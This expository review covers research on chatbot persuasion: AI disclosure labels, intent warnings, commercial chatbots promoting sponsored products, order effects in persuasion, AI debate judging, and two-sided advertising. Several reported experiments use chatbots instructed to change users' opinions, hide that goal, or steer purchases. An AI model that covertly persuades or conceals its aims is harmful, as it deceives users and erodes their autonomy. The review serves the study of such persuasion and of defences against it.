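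Regulators have mostly required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure affects persuasion, and whether it helps to disclose the chatbot's purpose as well.

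In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the chatbot's instructions and the policies from an earlier British experiment on political persuasion, choosing policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same card with an added disclosure of intent, which said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the chatbot's position and method, and quoted its instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal.

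Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The study was large enough to rule out a label effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction. The label probably made little difference because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of each group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

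These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about why and how others try to influence them, and in this model, recognising a persuasion attempt changes how people respond. After the intent disclosure, people were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They also reported more counterarguing, by half a point on a seven-point scale, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They were no angrier, which is weak evidence against reactance. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked these questions after measuring opinions, so people who had not been convinced may simply have described themselves as more critical.

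It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked. The researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the group without a disclosure had a hint of its purpose. The third group also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and this may have lowered their trust more than learning that it had a goal.

A warning about chatbots in general had a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told Americans that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may "present information in a biased or selective way". Participants then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that usually argued against their opinion. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing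 policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side it would argue for.

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). In the second study, the general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points out of 100 and the more specific one by 3.50. The small difference suggests that people didn't need to know the chatbot's position in advance, which its first message would have revealed anyway. But with about 400 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either version, and the effect of the general warning alone was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .053).

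The figure of one half is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average. Both calculations show a real effect, but they weight the topics differently. The 8.42 is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 16.34. It doesn't measure persuasion alone, because the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle when people are asked again.

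Both chatbot experiments also found larger effects than the older research would predict, since warnings in that research did almost nothing on average for issues of little personal consequence. The British participants rated the importance of their policies at only 43 out of 100. A conversation may leave more room for resistance than a recorded speech, because people can type objections and ask questions. People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no disclosure.

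### A warning that did not stop people buying

A warning achieved much less in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When a search engine placed those books near the top of its results, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, the figure was 61.2 per cent.

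Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

Sample size doesn't explain the difference from the political experiments. Each condition had around 400 people, and the published standard errors give a 95 per cent interval for the warning's effect from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The chatbot had added 38.8 points to the search engine's rate, so halving its influence would have required a drop of about 19 points, which the interval rules out. The results are closer when measured in standard deviations. A drop of 12.5 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the same as the effect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, so an equal absolute effect is just possible.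 A warning may remove a fixed amount of influence, leaving more when the persuader is stronger.

The difference more likely comes from what people learned before the conversation. Shoppers learned which products the chatbot would promote, but not how it would promote them. Political participants either read that a chatbot may select its evidence or saw its instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. "Sponsored" labels are also so familiar from shopping sites that people may not connect them with the chatbot's advice. On average, warned shoppers correctly identified only about a third of the promoted books, counting those who noticed no bias as identifying none.

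A later part of the experiment supports this. The researchers let people swap their book for a dollar, then explained the experiment and offered the swap again. The second time, the share who kept their book was about five percentage points lower, whether or not they had received the warning. If people had already learned what mattered from the warning, the explanation should have changed fewer of their minds.

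Shopping also differs from politics in ways that would weaken any warning. Petty and Cacioppo's students had an opinion to defend, while a person browsing for a book may have none. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the others, and taking the chatbot's suggestion was a reasonable way to save time. The outcome was also a single choice, so someone who became slightly more doubtful about a recommended book could still prefer it to every alternative. A scale of 0 to 100 would have recorded that doubt.

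Salvi and colleagues did not vary the wording of the warning, and neither political team tried its warning on shoppers, so their studies can't separate these explanations. Giving book buyers the detailed intent disclosure would be a direct test. If they still bought the sponsored books, the wording could not be the main reason.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer preparation, which worked on decisions about money. Participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated model answers and chose the responses that earned the highest reward, and they saw how such training can produce persuasive or biased text. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a featured hotel.

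The training reduced the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42 per cent. If half of the comparison group had gone along with it, about 37 per cent of the trained group would have done so. With only 274 participants, the result barely reached significance (*p* = .045), and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to two thirds. Trained participants went along with the chatbot less often in all three situations, including the hotel booking, but each situation had too few participants to give a reliable result on its own, so it is unclear whether the training works for purchases.

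### Does a warning help people tell good arguments from bad ones?

Orchinik and Rand found that the warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100, give or take about 1.5. As with the misinformation games, the warning may have made people better judges of what they heard or only more doubtful. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warning to people hearing accurate and misleading cases. Orchinik and Rand list this as future work, and say that their political topics mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides.

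Until such a test shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that a warning weakens true and false arguments alike. Such a warning makes readers more accurate on average only if the AI is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose an AI argues for the right answer with probability *q*, and its argument moves a reader's confidence by *s* points towards whichever answer it defends. The reader's confidence in the right answer then changes by an average of *s*(2*q* − 1) points. If *s* is 12 and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the reader gains 7.2 points on average, and a warning that halves *s* reduces the gain to 3.6. If the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time, the same warning reduces an average loss of 7.2 points to 3.6. At 50 per cent, the average change is zero with or without the warning.

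Only Fan and colleagues report results that bear on selectivity, and those results are mixed. Trained participants were less likely to give to Save the Children, so an honest appeal lost support too. Among those who paid anything, the trained group gave more to the charity (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that gave no reason ($43.18 against $60.82). This suggests better judgement, but few people paid in some groups, and the training had affected who paid.

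Honest persuaders may also lose support by being open about their aims. After the intent disclosure, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, although the chatbot had followed the same instructions with everyone. A health agency that disclosed its aims in the same detail might lose influence and goodwill, even if everything its chatbot said was true.

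### How much of a rival's effect could a warning provide?

When two AI systems argue for opposite answers, their judge can see that each is making a case. A person talking to one chatbot may not realise that it is arguing for a side. If people resist persuasion better with two opposing AIs than with one chatbot, the rival's arguments may be responsible, but so may learning that the first AI had a side. A warning might then provide part of the benefit without a second advocate.

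How well a rival's presence warns the judge depends on when the judge learns of it. People in the forewarning studies knew in advance that a persuasive message was coming, and the evidence suggests that they used the time to think. A judge who is told about the rival before the first speech can do the same. If the rival appears unexpectedly after the first speech, the judge learns of the first speaker's intent to persuade too late to think beforehand, but can still go back over what that speaker said.

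A warning's effect also depends on whether people can think of objections or missing facts themselves. Students who disliked the idea of a new exam could easily think of objections to it. A judge facing an unfamiliar scientific question may know that an AI is presenting selective evidence without knowing what is missing. The warned shoppers were in a similar position because they relied on the chatbot to tell them about the books. A second advocate should add most to a warning in these cases, because it can name the missing evidence or a better book, but none of the four chatbot studies included one.

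Researchers could randomly assign judges to read one AI's case with no disclosure, the same case with a disclosure that the AI is trying to persuade them, or a debate between that AI and a rival. If judges who saw the disclosure resisted wrong answers as well as those who read the debate, the warning would be enough for that purpose. The researchers would also have to compare the groups when the first AI was right.

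## Which side gains from going first or last: Miller and Campbell's trial experiment

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the first of two advocates to speak has an advantage. In 1925 Frederick Lund reported that college students shown both sides of a controversial issue were influenced more by whichever side they saw first. He called this the law of primacy in persuasion. Most researchers accepted it until 1950, when Cromwell found an advantage for the side that came last.

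Hovland's group at Yale devoted a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, to the question. In one of its experiments, which Cohen describes, Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's work. Half the participants heard the case for a proposal first, half heard the case against it first, and all filled in a questionnaire after each side. A few groups favoured the first side, but most favoured the second. Hovland and Mandell suspected that Lund's students had tried harder to learn the first message, and that stating an opinion straight after it had committed them to that opinion. Their instructor had also presented both sides, and they may have taken the first as the instructor's own view.

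Another experiment in the book tested whether commitment helps the side heard first. Students who didn't know that an opposing message was coming heard one side and wrote down their opinions, half of them for publication and half anonymously. The opposing message then had less effect on those who had written for publication. The researchers thought these students didn't want to look inconsistent. Writing an anonymous opinion did not protect the first side in this way.

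Abraham Luchins studied a single source that contradicts itself. His participants read two descriptions of a stranger, one as an introvert and the other as an extrovert, and the description they read first dominated their impression of him. When Luchins warned people beforehand that first impressions can mislead, the second description dominated instead. Between the two descriptions, a warning also produced a recency effect, though a weaker one, and so did a few arithmetic problems. Because such small changes reversed the advantage of going first, it is unlikely to be a general law.

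### A lawsuit over a vaporizer

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell noticed that in most of these experiments, people heard the two sides one after the other and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), they varied both the delay between the sides and the delay before asking for opinions.

Miller and Campbell used the transcript of a real trial in which the plaintiff sought damages for a defective vaporizer. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* explains, they edited it to put everything supporting the plaintiff in one long block and everything supporting the defendant in another. Some college students got the plaintiff's block first and others got the defendant's. Hardly any of them knew anything about the case, so they had no earlier opinion that might favour one side.

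The second block followed the first either immediately or a week later, and the students gave their opinions either immediately after the second block or a week after it, making four combinations.

| Delay between the sides | When students gave their opinion | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediately | Neither |
| None | A week later | First |
| A week | Immediately | Second |
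| A week | A week later | Between the two results above |

The same two blocks of text therefore favoured the first side or the second depending only on timing. If the councillor and the shopkeeper both speak on Monday and residents vote the following Monday, the councillor should want to go first. If they speak a week apart and residents vote right after the second speech, she should want to go last.

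Miller and Campbell also tested what the students remembered. When a week separated the two blocks, students recalled much more of the side they had just heard, and their opinions also favored that side. But recall did not explain the first side's advantage when the blocks ran back to back and the test came later.

### How forgetting could favour the last speaker

Miller and Campbell's explanation starts from how people forget. People forget the most soon after learning something, and in each later period of the same length they lose a smaller share of what they still remember. So if two memories are equally strong today, the older one will fade more slowly from now on.

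To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each message starts with an influence of 100, which falls to 100/(1 + *t*) after *t* days. That is 50 after one day, 12.5 after a week and 6.7 after two weeks. Suppose also that when the messages are back to back, the first is an hour older than the second.

| Delay between the sides | Test | First message | Second message | Lead of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
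| None | Immediate | 96.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| None | A week later | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| A week | Immediate | 12.5 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| A week | A week later | 6.7 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

The second message does best when it comes a week after the first and the test follows immediately, because the first has already had its steepest loss and the second has lost nothing. If the test comes a week after the second message, that message has had its steep loss too, and its lead shrinks to 5.8. If the messages were back to back and the test comes a week later, the first is only an hour older, which hardly matters by then, and the lead almost vanishes.

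Forgetting alone puts the conditions in the right order, but it can produce only a recency effect or a tie, whereas Miller and Campbell also found a primacy effect. They suggested that the first message always has some advantage of its own, which recency often hides. In the illustration, a permanent bonus of 4 for the first message would produce the primacy effect. The two sides would tie when there is no delay at all, the first would lead by 3.9 when the messages are back to back and the test is delayed, and the second would still lead by 83.5 and 1.8 in the other two conditions.

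That matches the results, but four results are easy to match when both the bonus and the speed of forgetting can be adjusted to fit. Waiting longer than Miller and Campbell's maximum of one week would be a harder test. With these numbers, the first message would overtake the second about nine days after the second was presented, even if the two had been a week apart.

### What forgetting does not explain

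The advantage of going first, called the primacy effect, doesn't seem to come from memory. Cohen concluded from the research up to 1964 that going first makes a statement easier to believe but no easier to remember. He suggested that people hear the first side before they know the objections to it, and hear the second more critically because they already know the first. The first speaker can increase this advantage by preparing the audience for the objections, as Lumsdaine and Janis's two-sided programme did.

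Recall is a poor guide to opinion in other experiments too. In *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*, Johnson (1970) had students read statements for and against their university's pass-fail grading system and tested their attitudes either immediately or a week later. Their final attitudes correlated only .09 with how much they recalled and .46 with how far they accepted the arguments. If opinions depended on which arguments people could still remember, the correlation with recall should have been much higher. The correlation with acceptance is less informative, since accepting the arguments for a policy is close to favouring it.

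People may instead form an opinion while they listen and later remember the opinion without the reasons. In that case, a message's influence may fade at a different rate from the memory of its arguments, and Miller and Campbell's curve describes the memory rather than the influence.

Johnson's thesis was also a partial replication, but it did not reproduce the primacy effect after a week. It also found no recency effect in the immediate test, though neither had the 1959 experiment. Unlike the students who read about the vaporizer, Johnson's students presumably already had views on the topic, their own grades, so each message may have gained less from going first or last.

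Courtroom experiments have also produced conflicting results, even when they use similar timing. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's claim that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington thought earlier experiments had not simulated a trial properly. He kept the structure of a criminal trial in his own and found primacy. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, reviewed this literature and found the results so mixed that they declined to predict a direction for their own two experiments.

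Engel and his colleagues gave 221 people in the first experiment and 332 in the second the case of Hans, an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Participants read twelve pieces of information on a screen, each once, and then decided whether he was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first, some read the evidence in his favour first, and others read the two kinds alternately. In both experiments, evidence counted for more when it came late. The researchers therefore favoured German procedure, which gives the defendant the last word, over American federal procedure, which gives it to the prosecution.

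Midway through, they also asked about half of the participants which way they were leaning. Asking made no difference to the recency effect, although one might expect stating a leaning to tie people to what they had read first. Everyone answered anonymously, so this fits the earlier result that only a public statement has that effect.

These participants saw all the evidence in one session and gave their verdict immediately afterwards. Miller and Campbell found no advantage for either side under those conditions. The results may differ because twelve separate facts are easier to reweigh one at a time than two long blocks of testimony. No meta-analysis of opposing messages seems to have settled how much the order matters on average.

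### The speaker's message and the speaker's place

Part of the disagreement may come from what the speakers said. Engel and colleagues recount that in Insko's 1962 courtroom experiment, order mattered only for some pairs of messages. The second speaker had the advantage when only the second dealt with the opposing evidence. The first speaker had the advantage when only the first dealt with it and participants knew from the start that the case was in dispute.

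In both cases, the speaker who had answered the other side had the advantage. The apparent effect of speaking order may therefore be partly an effect of sidedness. In experiments where both advocates give one-sided messages, neither can gain in this way.

### Readers who think hard

Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, proposed that whether the first or last message has more influence depends on how much people think about the messages. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic mattered to the readers personally. The first message had more influence on readers' final opinions when the situation encouraged them to think hard, and the last message had more influence when it did not.

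They reasoned that an opinion built on careful thought is stronger, and so survives a later attack. Someone who has thought through the case for a bus lane has her own reasons for wanting one by the time the shopkeeper speaks against it. Someone who only half listened has few reasons to resist the shopkeeper's argument, and goes with it because it is the most recent. This could account for the bonus that Miller and Campbell needed, but unlike their explanation, it predicts that a careful reader should favour the first side even in an immediate test.

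A 2001 study by Richard Petty and colleagues, including Wegener, complicates this account. They gave people arguments for and against an exam policy and varied whether the arguments came in distinct chunks. With chunks, people who enjoy thinking favoured the first side and others favoured the last, as Haugtvedt and Wegener would predict. Without chunks, the pattern reversed. Perhaps careful readers settle on an opinion when a message has a clear end, and hold back when more arguments keep coming. AI debates usually alternate short turns, so a careful judge won't necessarily favour the side that opened.

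The other complication comes from Philip Tetlock's research on how people form impressions of others, which Steven Smith summarises in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*. People who felt responsible for a decision, or thought it important, showed weaker primacy and recency effects. This suggests that thinking harder makes people fairer to both sides, rather than just moving the advantage from the last speaker to the first. But the two literatures used different tasks. Also, a topic that affects people personally gives them a reason to want a particular answer, while responsibility for a verdict need not. In that respect, a judge in an AI debate is closer to Tetlock's participants.

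### Updating after each argument or only at the end

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a more exact account in 1992, in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief, which works as an anchor, and moves it when new evidence arrives:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ₋₁ is the old belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and *S*ₖ is the new one. *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly the new evidence *x*ₖ supports the claim, from −1 to 1, and *R* is the point of comparison, which is 0 when people only judge whether the evidence is for or against the claim. The weight *w*ₖ is proportional to *S*ₖ₋₁ for opposing evidence and to 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ for supporting evidence, so opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and supporting evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

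A resident might start at 0.5 on whether the bus lane will work, then hear two equally strong messages, the councillor's with a value of +0.6 and the shopkeeper's with a value of −0.6. With the constants of proportion set to 1, if the councillor speaks first, the resident's belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The shopkeeper then lowers it to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68. In both orders, the resident ends up closer to the last speaker's view, without having forgotten anything.

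The result changes if he waits until the end before forming a judgement. The first piece of evidence then sets the anchor, and he makes a single adjustment for everything else. Suppose each speaker makes two arguments of the same strength as before, with the councillor's two first. Her opening argument sets the anchor at 0.80. The remaining three average (0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.2, so he ends at 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.64, on the councillor's side. If he had updated after every argument, he would have ended at about 0.15, firmly on the shopkeeper's side.

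The model therefore predicts recency when people judge step by step, and primacy when they judge a few simple items at the end. Hovland and Mandell asked for opinions after each side and mostly found recency, as the model predicts. Engel and colleagues describe a 1998 legal experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson with a similar result. People who estimated the chance of guilt after each piece of evidence favoured what came last, while those who judged only at the end favoured it only if they had received background information. But in Vernon Stone's 1969 study, mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side and still favoured the side they had read first.

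Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update as they go when the material is complex, even if nobody asks for a verdict until the end. This would explain why asking for a leaning made no difference in Hans's case. It also makes the model harder to refute, because a researcher who finds a recency effect in a final judgement can always attribute it to the complexity of the material.

The formula does not include time. A reader who updates after each message should reach the same belief whether the messages are an hour or a week apart, and should still hold it a week later. Miller and Campbell's main finding is that these intervals matter, but their model does not include when people make up their minds. An AI product could vary both. It might show two cases together or days apart, and might ask for the user's opinion once or after every turn.

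### When the second AI can read the first

In nearly all of this research, the second message did not reply to the first. Miller and Campbell cut their transcript into two fixed blocks so they could reverse the order. Bailenson and Rips (1996) pointed out in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* that past studies of order had mostly used lists of evidence, not dialogues in which people try to convince each other. In a dialogue, the later speaker has the advantage of being heard last and also knows what the opponent has just said.

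Designers of AI debates have to choose between sequential and simultaneous turns. In a sequential debate, one AI argues and the other reads the argument before replying. With three turns each, the second AI can answer all three of its opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two. In a simultaneous debate, both AIs write each turn without seeing the other's, so each can answer only its opponent's first two turns.

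Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both simultaneous and sequential debates. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, in turns of about 200 words. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. In the sequential debates, it significantly favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

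With 290 verdicts per pairing, the second speaker needed to win about 56 per cent for the result to be distinguishable from chance, and most pairings were well beyond that. The second speaker's share probably also had a ceiling, because the judge gave an average of 86 per cent of its verdicts on a question to the same answer, whoever was arguing. If each answer came second equally often, the second speaker could not have won more than about 64 per cent overall, and the judge's preference for one answer would have decided far more debates than speaking order did.

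The way the models got their sides may have inflated the second speaker's advantage. Before a sequential debate, one model chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own, and its opponent took the other. The models often chose the side that this judge would like. But the judge that decided the debate had no such persona and had instructions to be objective, and the models were less persuasive when they argued against their own earlier answers. If the model that chose its side also spoke first, the second speaker would often have been left with the stronger position. Fixing the sides in advance and having each model defend both sides, speaking first and second, would remove this doubt.

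Human memory also can't explain the result, because the judge was a language model that had the whole transcript. Either the extra reply helped, or the model gives more weight to whatever comes last. The sequential debates can't show which, because the same speaker always had both the extra reply and the last turn.

### What swapping the order fixes

Simultaneous turns remove the extra reply. They also let researchers swap the order, because neither turn in a round refers to the other. Swapping a sequential debate would put answers before the arguments they answer. Carro and colleagues swapped the arguments in their simultaneous debates and averaged the judge's decisions across the two orders. In their next experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used only simultaneous debates and cited the earlier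 advantage for second speakers as the reason. They prepared 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with the turns swapped.

Suppose judges choose the right answer 70 per cent of the time when it comes last in each round and 50 per cent when it comes first. If half of them see each order, 60 per cent choose correctly, and neither side gains overall from its position. That figure is useful to an experimenter testing whether debate works, or to a company that doesn't want its product to favour one side.

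The average doesn't describe any one reader's chances, though, because each reader sees only one order. A reader who gets the less helpful order has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the other readers. At least one reader in five would have given a different answer if the order had been reversed, and none of those readers can tell that they were affected. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each person judged a single debate and so saw only one order.

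An AI judge can read the debate a second time with the turns reversed and no memory of the first reading. If its two verdicts differ, the system can report that the answer depended on the order. A person can't do this, because she already knows both cases when she starts again. A second person could read the debate in the other order, but that takes twice as many readers. The system could instead warn the reader about first impressions, as Luchins did. But his warning replaced a primacy effect with a recency effect, so it could increase the bias of a reader who already favours whatever comes last.

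Practice may help more. In 1961 Norman Anderson and Alfred Barrios gave people a long series of messages, each with favourable and unfavourable parts. The primacy effect was strong at first but shrank as the series went on. People may have learned to take in each message as a whole, or they may just have lost interest. Someone who consults two AI advocates every day might also become less sensitive to which one comes first, but someone who uses them once, to decide about an operation or a mortgage, gets no such practice.

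## Advertisements that admit a drawback, and whether buyers trust the seller more

Most people expect an advertisement to be one-sided, and they discount it accordingly. *When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, 2022) cites a 2020 Kantar survey in which only 38 per cent of consumers trusted advertising for information about products, less than any other source. A seller who admits a fault goes against what buyers expect. Since the 1970s, marketing researchers have tested whether buyers then believe more of the seller's other claims, and whether they buy more. Most of the advertisements in these experiments are nonrefutational two-sided messages, which admit a fault without answering it.

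### Giving up one claim to make the others believable

Settle and Golden (1974), in *Attribution Theory and Advertiser Credibility*, tested two versions of advertisements for five products. One version claimed the product was superior on every feature listed, while the other said it was not superior on some of them. People were more confident in the second version's claims. They also expected the product to be just as valuable, although that version credited it with fewer advantages.

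Admitting a drawback can increase buyers' trust in the seller without making the product more attractive. Suppose an advertisement lists five advantages, each worth 20 points to a buyer who thinks each claim has a 60 per cent chance of being true. The product's expected value is 100 × .60 = 60 points. If the seller admits that the product lacks one of these advantages, and the buyer's confidence in each of the other four rises to 75 per cent, the expected value is still 80 × .75 = 60 points.

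If all the advantages together are worth *V* and the seller gives up one worth *v*, buyers' confidence in the rest has to rise by a factor of *V*/(*V* − *v*) for the seller to break even. Giving up a fifth of the value requires a 25 per cent rise in confidence, from 60 to 75. Giving up a feature worth 5 points out of 100 requires a rise of only about 5 per cent, from 60 to 63. The seller therefore loses least by giving up features that buyers hardly care about.

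Hansen and Scott disputed the study's concepts, methods and conclusions. Golden answered that people in an advertising experiment are not naive, so they draw partly on their past experience of advertising to explain what they read. That defence is reasonable, but it limits the finding. If an admission impresses people because advertisers rarely make one, it should impress them less once admissions become common.

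These experiments also have to measure belief in the same claims in both versions of the ad. Suppose a reader rates her confidence in three claims at 8 out of 10 and in two others at 5, for an average of 6.8. If the advertiser drops the two doubtful claims, the average rises to 8, even though she hasn't changed her mind about any of the claims.

### Why buyers might believe a seller who admits a fault

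Settle and Golden based their prediction on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain what others do. The theory includes Harold Kelley's discounting principle, which says that people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when they can see another. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of someone who praises a car. A listener will probably conclude that the car is good, but if she learns that the speaker is trying to sell it, she has a second explanation for the praise and becomes less sure about the car.

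The wish to make a sale explains a seller's praise more easily than it explains his admission that a car is noisy. A buyer who hears the admission therefore concludes that the car is noisy and that the seller is reporting what he knows. She may then believe his praise too, but that inference is weak, because a seller who is honest about the noise can still lie about something else, such as the brakes.

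On this account, an admission should earn trust only if the seller makes it voluntarily. Buyers have no reason to credit a company for printing a warning that the law requires. An admission should also matter most to buyers who were suspicious to begin with, since those who already believe the seller have little distrust to overcome.

In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues found that consumers who were sceptical of advertising considered the two-sided advertisement more credible than the one-sided one and were more willing to buy the product after seeing it. Less sceptical consumers trusted both versions equally and were equally willing to buy after either. A single admission was enough to make the sceptics trust the advertisement as much as the other consumers did. Martin Eisend had compared several explanations of two-sided advertising in 2007 and found that the one based on attribution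 theory fitted the data best.

The participants' scepticism predated the study, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in other ways. Hernandez and colleagues interpret their results through the persuasion knowledge model, in which experience helps people tell fair persuasion from misleading persuasion. But they varied whether the advertisement admitted a weakness, not whether the advertiser was honest. The sceptics responded to a sign of honesty that a dishonest seller could copy, so a calculated admission might work best on the most sceptical buyers.

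### Does the extra trust sell anything?

The table shows how two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones in O'Keefe's review, for advertisements and for other topics.

| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, drawback unanswered | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Advertisement, drawback answered | No reliable difference (few studies) | No reliable difference (few studies) |
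| Other topic, objection unanswered | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Other topic, objection answered | Higher | Higher |

Admitting a drawback without answering it raised credibility only in advertisements, which fits the attribution account. People expect a seller to hide faults, but they may not expect this of a speaker on a public question, so the speaker gets less credit for admitting one. The gain in trust may also explain why unanswered drawbacks did no harm in advertisements but reduced support for the speaker's position on other topics. In the calculation above, higher confidence in the remaining claims exactly made up for the lost advantage.

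In a 2006 meta-analysis, Eisend also found that two-sided advertisements raised credibility, but he found that they improved attitudes towards the product as well.

The two reviews could differ for several reasons. Eisend could include seven more years of research. He also counted some results more than once, which gives those studies extra weight and makes the average look more precise than it is, without necessarily raising it. The choice of outcome also matters, because a buyer can think better of a company for its honesty and still choose a product without the fault.

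The reviews may also have pooled different kinds of admission. Eisend considered how much negative information an advertisement contained, how important it was, where it appeared, whether the seller had volunteered it, and whether it was connected to a benefit. If these conditions change the effect, a review that includes more advertisements admitting trivial faults will report a better average than one that includes more admitting serious faults.

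### How much to admit

In *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion*, Crowley and Hoyer (1994) tried to explain the inconsistent results by specifying how much negative information to include, where to put it and which features it should concern. They drew partly on the theory of optimal arousal, which holds that people prefer a moderate amount of stimulation to very little or a great deal. An advertisement that only praises the product is dull because everyone expects praise. One admission makes it more interesting, but a long list of faults gives people a reason not to buy. A moderate amount of negative information should therefore work best.

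The earlier calculation gives the same shape if each further admission adds less trust than the one before. Suppose the first raises the buyer's confidence in the remaining claims from 60 to 75 per cent, the second to 80 and the third to 82. If the seller gives up a feature worth 5 points with each admission, the expected value goes from 60 to 71, 72 and then 70, so two admissions are best. If each feature is worth 20 points, the values are 60, 60, 48 and 33, and the seller gains nothing from admitting any fault. The best number of admissions depends on how much the features given up are worth, so a rule such as "admit two faults" can't hold for every product.

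Admitting a drawback does an advertisement less harm if the drawback is evidence for a benefit. *When Small Means Comfortable*, a 2003 study of two-sided advertising, used the example of a small place, which suggests a cosy atmosphere. Admitting drawbacks made the source more credible. When a drawback was logically connected to a benefit, people also thought better of that benefit, especially if they had enough time to think about the message. If a laptop's main attraction is that it is light, the seller might likewise admit that the screen is small. This works even if the buyer doesn't trust the seller more, because she can see for herself why a laptop with a small screen would be lighter.

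### A small flaw and a distracted buyer

*When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) reports experiments in which thinking time had the opposite effect. It proposes that learning of a minor flaw can make a product more attractive to buyers, but only if they are paying little attention and have already heard something good about the product.

In the first experiment, 141 people read about hiking boots online. One description listed only good points, beginning with an orthopaedic sole. In the other, the boots were described as coming in only two colours instead of many. Half of the readers had to keep their eyes on the screen and count how often they looked away, which left them less able to think about the boots.

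In the second experiment, on a hot day on a university campus, the experimenter offered 235 students chilled chocolate bars at about half price. The offer came either while they were walking around or just before an exam, when they had other things on their minds. Some students heard that the bar was a bit broken and could see this through the wrapper. In the third experiment, 83 people read that some champagne glasses had an elegant design, and half of them also read that the glasses didn't come in a hard box. The researchers used a questionnaire to separate people who look at the whole from those who analyse details, and treated the first group as the less careful thinkers.

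| Product and measure | Buyers | Only good points | With a small flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots, interest in buying (1 to 7) | Distracted | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| | Attentive | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate, average number of bars bought | About to take an exam | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| | Walking around | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Glasses, willingness to try (1 to 5) | Look at the whole | 2.74 | 3.83 |
| | Analyse details | 3.94 | 2.83 |

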